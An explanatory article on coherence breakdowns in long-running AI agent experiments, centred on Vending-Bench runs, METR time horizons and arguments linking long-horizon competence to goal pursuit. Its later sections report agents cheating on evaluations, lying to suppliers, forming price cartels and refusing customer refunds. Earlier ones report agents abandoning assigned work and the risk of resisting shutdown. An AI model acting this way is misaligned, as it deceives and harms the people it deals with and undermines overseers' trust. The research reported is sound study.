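# Coherence breakdowns in long-running AI agent experiments, 2024 to 2026

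## What a long-running agent is and what counts as a breakdown

A long-running AI agent is a language model that software calls repeatedly, for hours, weeks or months, to work towards a goal without a person directing each step. Since 2024, researchers, companies and hobbyists have let such agents keep shops, play video games, broadcast radio and work together in online "villages". Some agents stayed coherent, but many fell into loops, false beliefs or confusion about what they were, and some of these later resumed useful work. The failures are interesting because models that do well on hard exams have failed at jobs whose every step is easy.

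### The loop, the window and the notes

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The software around it, called the harness or scaffolding, lets it act and appear to remember. The harness includes the model's prompts, tools, memory and rules for what it sees at each step. It sends the model instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details needed to use it, such as an e-mail to send. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. An agent is a model running in this loop, and a run is one continuous attempt, from its start to its end or shutdown.

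*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a simple example of the loop. It simulates a vending-machine business in which the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate. Each morning, the agent receives a message listing what customers bought and any new e-mail. It calls a tool to read its mail and finds a wholesaler's answer about products. It replies with an order that gives quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge, and the goods arrive a few days later. For physical tasks, the agent sends written instructions to a sub-agent, a second model that stands in for a person on site and can load products, collect cash and set prices. The agent can ask the sub-agent afterwards how the work went. It then saves a few lines about the day and calls a tool to end it.

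None of this is hard. The trouble is that Monday's order still matters on Thursday, and by then the agent has read and written a good deal of other text. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one step, and engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Once the record outgrows the window, the harness has to leave something out. Most runs of the vending business used truncation: the harness passed on the latest 30,000 tokens and cut whatever was older. (That was a choice of the experimenters. The models could have taken in at least three times as much.)

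The other common method is summary, or compaction, in which a shorter account replaces the older text. This keeps some version of the early facts, but the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, warns that a goal becomes less accurate when a harness summarises it and then summarises the summary. He also reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found summaries insufficient for very long jobs and moved to full resets, in which the harness ends the session and starts a new one from a structured handoff file. A bigger context window helps only to a limited extent, because performance declines as the window fills, well before the hard limit.

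An agent can also save notes, which are text stored outside its context window that it can read again later. The vending agent had a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database that it could search by similarity of meaning. Coding agents tend to use ordinary files. In one simple design that Osmani describes, a script repeatedly picks the next unfinished task from a list, calls the agent with a fresh window, runs tests and appends the outcome to a progress file. Notes only help if they are true and the agent reads them. A false line in the notes remains after every truncation, and the model later reads it as plain fact, without the circumstances that produced it.

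So a result about "the model" in a long run is nearly always a result about one model in one harness.

### Coherence and the ways it fails

Coherence means keeping beliefs, plans and actions consistent with one goal over a long run. A coherence breakdown is a stretch in which an agent able to do the single steps stops serving its goal. ("Belief" and "giving up" describe what an agent writes and does. They imply nothing about what, if anything, it is like to be one.)

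This definition excludes short-lived errors, such as a shop agent setting a silly price on Tuesday and correcting it on Wednesday. It also excludes failures by agents that cannot do the steps at all. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, says in a January note on the limits of its methods that the tasks models can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, owing to weaknesses such as poor perception. An agent that walks into the same wall for an hour because it cannot see it looks the same as an agent stuck in a loop, and it may have both problems.

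Being tricked is also different from a breakdown. If a customer gets free drinks by showing the agent a forged discount voucher, the agent has been gullible, but its actions were consistent with the information it had. A better test of coherence is whether it changes course when evidence of the fraud arrives.

The most important distinction for safety is between a breakdown and the competent pursuit of a bad aim. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, the model cheated on some tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. This behaviour was bad but highly focused, so it should not be classed as incoherence. The same is true of a shop agent that lies to its suppliers and makes a profit.

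The breakdowns themselves come in several kinds.

| Kind | What happens | How it might look in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the situation | The agent acts on a claim about its surroundings that the evidence does not support | It treats an order as delivered because the promised date has come |
| Loop | It repeats the same action or message without progress | It sends the same complaint every morning |
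| Derailment | It leaves the assigned goal for a side issue, often after a false belief | It stops selling and prepares a lawsuit |
| Goal drift | It moves away from the goal gradually, without a single clear break | Record-keeping takes a little more of each week until sales dry up |
| Identity confusion | It acts on false claims about what or who it is | It promises to bring the drinks round in person |
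| Invented success | It reports a result that it did not achieve | It logs a restock that never took place |
| Giving up | It stops trying while the goal is still within reach | It declares the business dead with money in the account |

These breakdowns overlap, and one can lead to another. For example, an agent with a false belief about a delivery can get an error message, complain about it, repeat the complaint in a loop, and be preparing a lawsuit by the end of the week. Readers of the transcript have to judge where one type of breakdown ends and the next begins, and two careful readers could divide the same run differently. Goal drift is the hardest to establish because no single moment shows it, so someone has to compare an early stretch of the run with a late one. Invented success has a known contributing cause. Osmani notes that models tend to grade their own work favorably and answer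 "yes" too often when asked whether they have finished.

Recovery is a return to useful work after a breakdown. The agent may recover unaided, for example by rereading its own records and finding the mistake. An event may prompt the recovery, such as a new e-mail that contradicts the false belief. A person may also help by correcting the notes or telling the agent what went wrong. If the agent needs such help every week, a year-long run does not show that it can work alone for a year.

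### What "ran for a year" can mean

Even without rescues, how long an agent kept going can be measured in messages, real time, tokens or simulated time. Backlund and Petersson capped a run at 2,000 messages. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time and used about 25 million tokens, and the longest covered 222 simulated days, or about seven months.

Tokens, simulated days and clock time can each overstate how much an agent has done. Token totals mostly count the same text repeatedly, because the model rereads its whole context window at every step. When messages are capped, an agent that does little each day gets through more simulated days, so an idle agent can seem to have lasted longer. In a month of clock time, an agent that wakes once an hour to take one action takes 720 actions, fewer than a vending agent can take in a day. The number of steps and the number of times the window's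 contents have been completely replaced probably matter most for coherence, because the agent can go wrong at any step, and each replacement removes evidence that might have helped it recover.

Osmani makes a related distinction between long-running execution, where a process stays up for days and may call the model thousands of times, and long-horizon reasoning, where the agent has to plan across many dependent steps and recover from a wrong turn. An agent can run for a year while doing very little long-horizon reasoning. In his view, long-running execution depends mostly on the harness, while long-horizon reasoning depends mostly on the model.

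### METR's time horizon

The figure people quote most often for how long AI agents can work is in none of these units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and takes the geometric mean of their successful times (for some tasks it relies on estimates). It runs the agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

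P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer and *h* is the horizon, the point at which P is one half. The paper put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand people. Running a shop for a year is harder to classify. Each day is a small job, and if the days were independent, the year wouldn't count as a year-long task in METR's sense, but stock, money and promises to customers connect them.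 A model could have a horizon of many hours and still lose track of a delivery.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports the result at third hand, citing The Information: models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures deserve some caution. The full title of the November update adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and on the previous set of tasks METR marked everything above 16 hours as unreliable. Its January note gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling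 mistake had cut recent models' values by up to 20%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the cheating.

METR's time horizon also depends on the kind of work tested. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Even the longer tasks are much shorter than a working week. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart dramatically overestimate the length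 of real research tasks an AI can do.

Naam is right about the gap, though METR had already described much of it. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so the horizon is closer to what a newly hired contractor could do than to what an experienced employee does. The first of OpenAI's figures had also improved, from 23% in March. At the time of the January note, METR had no tasks that involved a back-and-forth with a person. The note mentions this in passing, but it may be the more important gap for shops and villages.

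### The argument about goals

Why would anyone care whether a model can keep a vending machine stocked for months? One reason is commercial. Backlund and Petersson credit John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the speculation that long-term coherence is the missing piece between clever models and digital co-workers. What he said in May 2024 was weaker than that. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, proposed that models were already very smart token by token and were less useful than they could be because they could not stay coherent for more than a few minutes. Schulman agreed that current models might get stuck and lost, and thought that better long-horizon ability "might go quite far". But he expected other deficits to remain, perhaps in taste or in handling ambiguity, and did not think a little more coherence would be enough for artificial general intelligence.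 The strong version is mostly Patel's. (Schulman's guess about taste looks rather good next to METR's results on judgement.)

The other reason is danger. Nate Soares made the case in November 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He was answering people who took comfort from the fact that language models did not seem to want much. His argument goes roughly like this:

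1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To finish anyway, a system has to turn back towards the same target after each obstacle, however often that happens.
3. A system that does this "wants" the target in a behaviourist sense, which is a claim about its conduct and none about its inner states. So competence at long tasks and wanting arrive together.
4. The target need not be the one its makers trained it on or asked for. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans invented birth control.
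5. To such a system, an attempt to shut it down is one more obstacle.

Anyone who accepts all five has reason to treat sustained goal pursuit as a threshold. An agent that pursues a misaligned goal for months, despite setbacks, could do much more harm than one that loses track of it after ten minutes.

Soares calls the connection between the second and third steps almost tautological, and offers even less argument for the fourth. A later reviewer of the essay found its main insight correct but far from new, and listed three ways the conclusion might fail, none of which would refute the second step. An AI could want to finish its task but also want to act with integrity, and the second want could override the first when they conflict. It could want things in a way that does not lead it to turn on its overseers. Or people could keep humans in the loop instead of building systems that pursue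 long-term goals alone.

The second step is also the one that experiments with shops, games and villages can test. An experimenter gives an agent a known goal, lets it run into obstacles over a long period and records whether it returns to the goal. If the agents that do best over long runs are also the ones that keep returning to their goal, that supports the link Soares draws. These runs provide much less evidence about the fourth step. An agent that drifts has lost its assigned goal, which is weak evidence that it holds a different one, and some laboratory work suggests that models' errors become less systematic as tasks get longer.

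The harness confounds this test, though. Whenever the vending agent replied without using a tool, the software sent it a message telling it to continue its mission, so some of the persistence in such a run came from human-written code. One could take this as an answer to Soares, since engineers can redirect a model at every step and get long tasks done without the model itself steering towards anything for long. One could also reply that the model and harness together still steer, and that the behaviourist definition doesn't specify which part must do so. Both sides would need to know what brought the agent back in any particular recovery.

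## The first simulated vending business

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson released Vending-Bench in February 2025 through their company, Andon Labs. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so the scores are now a historical baseline. The paper is still useful because it prints long excerpts from the runs that went wrong. Vending-Bench grew out of Andon Labs' work building tests of dangerous capabilities for AI companies, and was meant to test whether a model could gather resources over a long period. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview with both founders on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Backlund said that any adult could do the job.

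### How the simulation worked

The standard agent used the setup already described, with the $500, the $2 daily fee, the 30,000-token window, the three kinds of notes and the sub-agent. Backlund and Petersson did not tell it that each run was capped at 2,000 messages. They scored each run on net worth, which is cash plus the value of unsold goods.

The agent's suppliers and customers were also simulated. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies. It drew on real product data, according to The Decoder's *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts*. Its instructions were roughly to answer as a supplier would, and they didn't tell it to cheat. Customers never wrote to the agent. To simulate their purchases, a language model first assigned each product a number for how strongly its sales responded to price. A simple formula then calculated sales from the agent's prices,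 with some randomness and adjustments for the weekday, season and weather. The agent saw only what sold and had to infer how price and these other factors affected sales.

Nine models took part. Each had five runs, with the probable exception of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. One person also did the job once, working for five hours through a chat interface with no prior knowledge of the simulation.

### The scores

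Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, finished with a mean net worth of $2,217.93. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $906.86, and the person made it to $844.05. On those figures Sonnet ran the business more than twice as well as a human being. But its worst run ended at $476, which is less than it started with, and in the worst runs of some models the agent never sold a single item. (The paper also says that every model had runs that ended in bankruptcy, which is hard to square with a Sonnet minimum of $476.)

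The averages combine runs in which the business got started with runs that collapsed early. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one very good run and four that failed within days without a sale. GPT-4o mini increased its net worth in two of five runs. It sold more items than the person did but priced them too low, and stopped operating around day 100.

In some of the good runs, Sonnet noticed that sales rose at weekends and adapted. The person missed that pattern, despite negotiating prices, trying a wide range of products and looking up sales statistics.

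Andon Labs later re-sorted its public leaderboard by each model's worst run, because Petersson thought this better showed how often a model fails badly. Among the models it added during 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 made a profit in all five runs. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only $968 and lost $56 in its worst run, but Petersson recalled no spectacular failure from it. This suggests that breakdowns became rarer in the Sonnet family before profits grew, though five runs are weak evidence. A model that breaks down in a fifth of its runs has about a one in three chance of completing five without a breakdown.

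### A delivery date mistaken for a delivery

Most of the collapses began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. After placing an order, the agent received an e-mail that confirmed it and gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it told the sub-agent to fill the machine. Deliveries could arrive later in the day, however, so the sub-agent found nothing to load and reported an error. The agent only needed to wait for the e-mail announcing the arrival or check the inventory again that evening. Instead, the models tried in different ways to solve a problem that did not exist.

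In the shortest Sonnet run, the agent searched the web for emergency contacts and wrote to an imaginary executive team that the business was about to fail. By message 245 it was giving formal notice of closure. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent thought it was failing and wanted to save its remaining money. Closing would have been defensible if the business had really been failing. But he and Backlund had built no way to close it, so the simulation kept charging the $2 fee. The agent believed the business was closed, so it decided that someone was stealing from it. By message 359 it was reporting an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's complaint centre, although the simulation was not programmed to send replies from the FBI.

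After that, the agent refused every automatic reminder to continue its mission. It wrote that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with the matter. It then began writing its refusals as mock documents. One was an entry in a federal crime database that cited the real American statute on computer fraud, and another was a notice that the laws of physics ruled out the business. At message 471 it wrote a stage direction describing its own silence, and the last message of the run, number 1,076, was blank.

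In the database entry, the agent put its losses at $24 and the money still "under attack" at $476. The lowest final net worth of any Sonnet run was also $476, so the entry probably comes from that run. If so, the best-known breakdown in the field cost twelve days' fees. The balance presumably stopped falling because simulated time advances when the agent uses its tools, and this agent had stopped using them. Net worth is a poor measure of how incoherent an agent has become, since an agent that stops completely loses less money than one that keeps working on the wrong thing.

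The second-shortest Sonnet run was less dramatic. The agent had not understood how to stock the machine, and it blamed the poor sales on the location. It looked into permits for a new site, tried to obtain a tax number and set up meetings to discuss other business models. A competent owner might do any of these things, which makes this a clearer case of derailment than the letters to the FBI.

The worst run of o3-mini also began with goods still in transit and a search for someone who could resolve the issue. Later the agent stopped calling tools properly. It wrote that it would now move to the next day, but in ordinary text that the software could not execute. The harness sent a reminder to use its tools, and the agent wrote the same thing again. This continued for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. The agent had used the same tools correctly earlier in the run, so this counts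 as a breakdown rather than a lack of ability.

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up. At message 1,729, it wrote that it had only a few dollars left, but its account still held about half of its starting money.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than Sonnet, ordered goods from a supplier named Adrian Everett. They arrived after the agent's only inventory check, and it concluded that Everett had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to him every day, at first giving him 30 days before legal action and eventually one second. By then it was demanding $272.50 for the goods, $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of its business, a total of $30,926.50. The agent did the arithmetic correctly and understood how a demand letter works, but it went 77 simulated days without looking in the storeroom. It then ordered its sub-agent to prepare a "thermonuclear" filing for the small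 claims court, and the daily fee used up its funds.

### The run that recovered

Backlund and Petersson found that runs rarely recovered from such loops, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash run did. At message 245 the agent wrote that its business had failed and that it could not continue. It then gave no useful response for hundreds of messages. Around message 970 it wrote a plea for something to do, offering to look up cat videos or write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine.

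The agent then began to write about itself in the third person, as a character in a story. At message 1,002, the character listlessly notices a new e-mail and, having nothing to lose, checks its inbox. About 80 messages later, it rereads the e-mail about the delivery and notices the date. The e-mail came after the failed attempt to restock, so the character concludes that the goods must have arrived after all. The agent asked the sub-agent to load the machine and then made some sales.

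The evidence that ended the breakdown had been in the inbox for most of the run. No person intervened, and no supplier wrote to clear things up. The agent recovered after it looked again at a record it had stopped consulting and compared one time with another. It is less clear why it looked. The story format may have helped by giving it something to write other than another refusal, or it may have been chance, and a single excerpt is not enough to tell which. Without the harness's automatic reminders, the run would have ended at message 245 with a declaration of failure.

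### Was a full memory to blame?

Backlund and Petersson state in the paper's abstract that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. In the analysis behind that statement, they claim only that a growing input cannot be the sole cause. For each model, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the 30,000-token context window filled up.

| Model | Day sales stopped | Day window was full | Difference |
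|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper takes this as evidence against the memory explanation.

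Nearly all of that result comes from one row. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its context window on day 111, which is unlike anything else in the table. Its mean net worth is also identical to its minimum, which is very unlikely across five separate runs, so the row is probably based on a single run. The correlation over the other eight models is about 0.81. (This is a new calculation from the paper's table, not one Backlund and Petersson report.) It stays between 0.79 and 0.85 if any one of those eight is also left out.

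A correlation of 0.81 doesn't prove that full memories stop sales, because a third factor could affect both the day memory fills and the day sales stop. An agent that reads and writes a great deal each day fills its context window and uses up its 2,000 messages in fewer simulated days. The two dates would then be correlated even if memory made no difference. The averages also obscure differences between runs, since a model's five runs could fail on very different days. The correlation therefore doesn't support either side, and a proper test would need both dates for every run.

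The paper's other arguments are stronger, though not equally so. All the models could accept far longer inputs than they received, which rules out only their hard input limits as the cause. It is more convincing that GPT-4o mini also deteriorated with a window of only 10,000 tokens, so the decline doesn't require a long input. The timing argument also holds without the Gemini row. If growing text were the whole problem, agents should fail while the window is filling, but Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full.

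A different memory problem is still possible. Once the context window is full, the agent works without its earliest records. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, five of them within 15 days. The agents were supposed to make up for the lost records with notes in a scratchpad, but Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that they mostly added to it and never really went back to find information in it. The human participant, by contrast, used it for suppliers' addresses and account numbers.

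Most of the trouble started when an agent misread the e-mail giving a delivery's expected date, and lost records can't explain that mistake. For most of the stronger models, the context window took around 50 days to fill, while a delivery took only a few days, so the e-mail was normally still in the window when the agent misread it. Memory loss is a more likely explanation for why so few agents recovered.

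Backlund and Petersson also varied the size of the context window, again with GPT-4o mini, and the agents with larger windows did worse. How often the agents used their notes did not differ significantly. This result seems to conflict with the abstract's claim, since it suggests that having more text in view does harm. Backlund has also since given a different account from the abstract's. In Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview from June 2026, he recalled that very full context windows crashing the models was almost the main takeaway, and added that labs were not yet training models for long contexts. The two accounts are compatible if a crowded window makes errors somewhat more likely every day without causing a collapse at the moment it fills. The window-size result is weak evidence, though, because it comes from one small model with highly variable runs.

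Later work on other tasks suggests that the content of the context window matters as much as the amount. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 88.0% of a set of hotel-expense tasks with its full history in context, 92.0% when the harness pruned old material, and 94.5% when the harness also added summaries. By contrast, *EcoGym* (2026), a set of simulated economies that includes a vending business, found that keeping a model's own earlier reasoning in context made its runs more stable, though this presumably depends on the reasoning being sound. In the Sonnet run that ended with the FBI, the recent history consisted largely of the agent's own emergency notices about a crime in progress, and a model tends to continue the kind of text it has just read.

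### How far to trust the results

Five runs per model show that breakdowns happen but are too few to estimate how often. The comparison with a person is weaker still because it rests on a single attempt, which can't show how much people vary. The evidence that people would rarely collapse is that this person, when asked, thought bankruptcy very unlikely. That guess is plausible but untested.

Vending-Bench also had no comparison with a simple program. Backlund said on the podcast that a fixed algorithm could do the basic job by tracking what sells and reordering it by e-mail. The agents were supposed to beat that by learning from sales over time and building relationships with suppliers. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) included such a baseline in a larger simulation with 20 machines and 180 simulated days. Four of the five 2026 models tested did worse than the rule-based program.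 The task is harder than the one in Vending-Bench, but the result raises the possibility that a simple program would have beaten some or all of the 2025 agents too.

Shi and colleagues also class Vending-Bench as neither open source nor grounded in real commercial data. They fitted their own demand model to the sales records of 99 real machines, whereas a language model made up the price responses in Vending-Bench. Their own price responses are also assumptions, which they say they did not validate. Grounding in real data matters a good deal for measuring profit, but less for the breakdowns, which came from misreading a delivery date and would look much the same with a more realistic economic model.

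The simulation was easier than a real business in some ways, because suppliers were honest and customers were silent. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the sequel added adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. The original simulation was also harder in some ways, because a real owner could have telephoned someone or closed the shop, and a real FBI office would presumably have turned the agent away. Andon Labs soon used almost the same code in a real shop in Anthropic's offices, where the agent could talk to people.

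The hidden message limit also distorts the scores, because an agent that does less each day gets more days to sell. Petersson thought the best Grok 4 runs covered perhaps three times as many days as others, because the agent spent more of its actions waiting. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, pointed out that Grok 4 made about four times as much money as the person over about five times as many days, so their earnings per day were comparable. Petersson agreed that profit per day might be the more interesting measure.

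The automatic reminder is the most serious obstacle to explaining why the agents got stuck. Petersson conceded on the podcast that receiving the same sentence repeatedly may be one reason runs fail. He argued that it is still worth knowing that models so easily confused are a long way from superintelligence. A Latent Space host made a related point about the FBI run, in which the agent kept trying to quit and kept losing another $2.

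Petersson's defence is reasonable for a benchmark that measures how capable agents are, but less convincing when the question is why they break down. An agent that repeats itself in answer to a repeated message may be doing what language models generally do with repetitive text, whether or not the job is long. The Gemini 2.0 Flash run complicates this explanation, because the same repeated message kept the agent going until it found the e-mail.

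The variations that Backlund and Petersson report do not separate these effects. With GPT-4o mini, they changed the window, the starting balance and the daily fee, but not the reminder. A starting balance of $100 cut sales significantly, and one of $2,500 raised them slightly, though the results varied too much to be sure. With a $5 daily fee, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the agent tended to get stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day.

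## Higher profits and deception in later business simulations

Andon Labs replaced its first simulation with Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. The starting money and the daily fee are unchanged, but the agent now has a full simulated year to run the machine, however many messages that takes (usually 3,000 to 6,000). An agent that does little each day therefore no longer gets extra days to sell. A run ends early only if the agent goes more than ten days in a row without paying the fee.

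Andon Labs also made the simulated business harsher, using what it had learned from real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the terms of a deal, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries arrive late, a trusted wholesaler can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. To compensate, the agent gets better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. Its instructions state that only the bank balance at the end of the year counts, so it has to turn its stock into cash before then.

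### Balances after a simulated year

The best average nearly tripled in ten months. The table below draws on the public leaderboard and on Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post from 24 September. The last column compares each average with the $63,000 that, according to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn.

| Model | Date | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
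|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 ± $1,367 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | by May 2026 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | $9,619 ± $1,338 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 ± $1,074 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 | 17% |
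| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 | 15% |

Newer models did not always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro earned the year before. Earnings rose steadily across Grok models, starting from Grok 4.3's $35. The $63,000 is an estimate, so the last column shows roughly how much room for improvement is left and is a poor guide to how well a person would do.

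Some of the rise in profits may come from better purchasing rather than coherence. Andon Labs says the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices, but only the steady tool use is a sign of coherence. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs as saying that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one supplier before it had a specification for the order, and the firm turned out to have closed. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. An agent like this could work towards profit every day of the year and still earn less than an equally persistent agent that negotiated better prices.

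The published averages and their ± figures show that none of the leaderboard's top ten models had a run that ended with nothing. If one of a model's five runs had, the standard error would be at least 25% of the average, and the standard deviation at least half of it, even if the other four runs had earned identical amounts. (With six runs, the number in the September post, the standard error would be at least 20%.) The largest ± in the top ten, relative to the average, is Opus 5's, at 19%, which is too small whether the ± stands for the standard error or the standard deviation. This is a new calculation from the published figures, and it would not detect an agent that got stuck for a month and then recovered.

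Some of the spread in results comes from luck. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a later business simulation, notes that runs vary because language models still write the suppliers' replies. The $245 difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is probably not meaningful.

Claude Opus 4.8's results show how hard it is to separate coherence from other skills. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it did much worse than earlier Opus models. It showed poor judgement by sending fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and by accepting prices about twice as high. But it also left its machine mostly empty, rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, with names such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". That behaviour looks more like goal drift,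 with record-keeping displacing selling.

Andon Labs suspected that memory problems explained why Opus 4.8 earned much less on its highest reasoning setting than on the setting below. On the highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it filled its context window more often and went through more than twice as many compactions. The lower earnings fit the idea that every summary omits something the agent needs. However, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published twelve days later, found that Claude Fable 5 earned about the same on every setting, so the effect may be specific to Opus 4.8.

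### Competition in the Arena

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own machine and score. They can e-mail one another, trade goods and send money. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a RuntimeWire article, reports that in the July 2026 games the agents knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. The agents could also complain to the management, which, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), sent the same automatic reply every time and never intervened.

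Claude Opus 4.6 drew attention for its conduct in February 2026. The website Claude World reports that it recruited all three of its rivals into a price agreement, at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars to desperate ones at a large markup. It told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that firm, though it was also ordering from others, and got 40% off. An Inc. newsletter prints part of the correspondence, in which the agent cites rival quotes of 50 to 80 cents for chips. Andon Labs says the agent made up those quotes.

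Andon Labs found none of this deception in Opus 4.8, which still joined price cartels, but less often. Opus 4.8 also earned less, but the other results don't indicate that honesty reduces profits in this simulation. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra, which holds the record, never lied, and that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and still scored well below Opus 4.7. It planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate that competitor's prices, and it told a supplier about a lower quote that did not exist. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. In other simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six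 times as many e-mails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and Andon Labs found that a larger share of them concerned coordination.

Opus 5 went further in July, proposing or joining cartels in all six of its Arena games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Across the six games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens because nothing clearly penalised it for doing so.

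Several reports attached the wrong score to this behaviour. TechRepublic presents $11,182 as Opus 5's average from a year of competition, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that it finished ahead of both rivals with that balance. But the chart in Andon Labs' September post gives $11,182 as Opus 5's result in solo runs. In the Arena, by TechFeed's account, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke its truces and kept its customers' money, yet finished behind Sol, which paid refunds. Its record came from the solo runs, where it dealt with suppliers but had no rivals.

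The conduct of the September 2026 models showed no clear pattern by company. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it lied to suppliers and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it kept goods it had not been charged for. It also won three of the four Arena games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

### Why a long deception takes coherence

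An agent that keeps up a deception for months has to know what is true, remember what it told each party and keep the same purpose while the text in its context window changes many times. The agents of early 2025 could not keep track of whether a delivery had arrived. If later agents can maintain a false story for half a year, they have become considerably more coherent, even though the deception itself is bad conduct.

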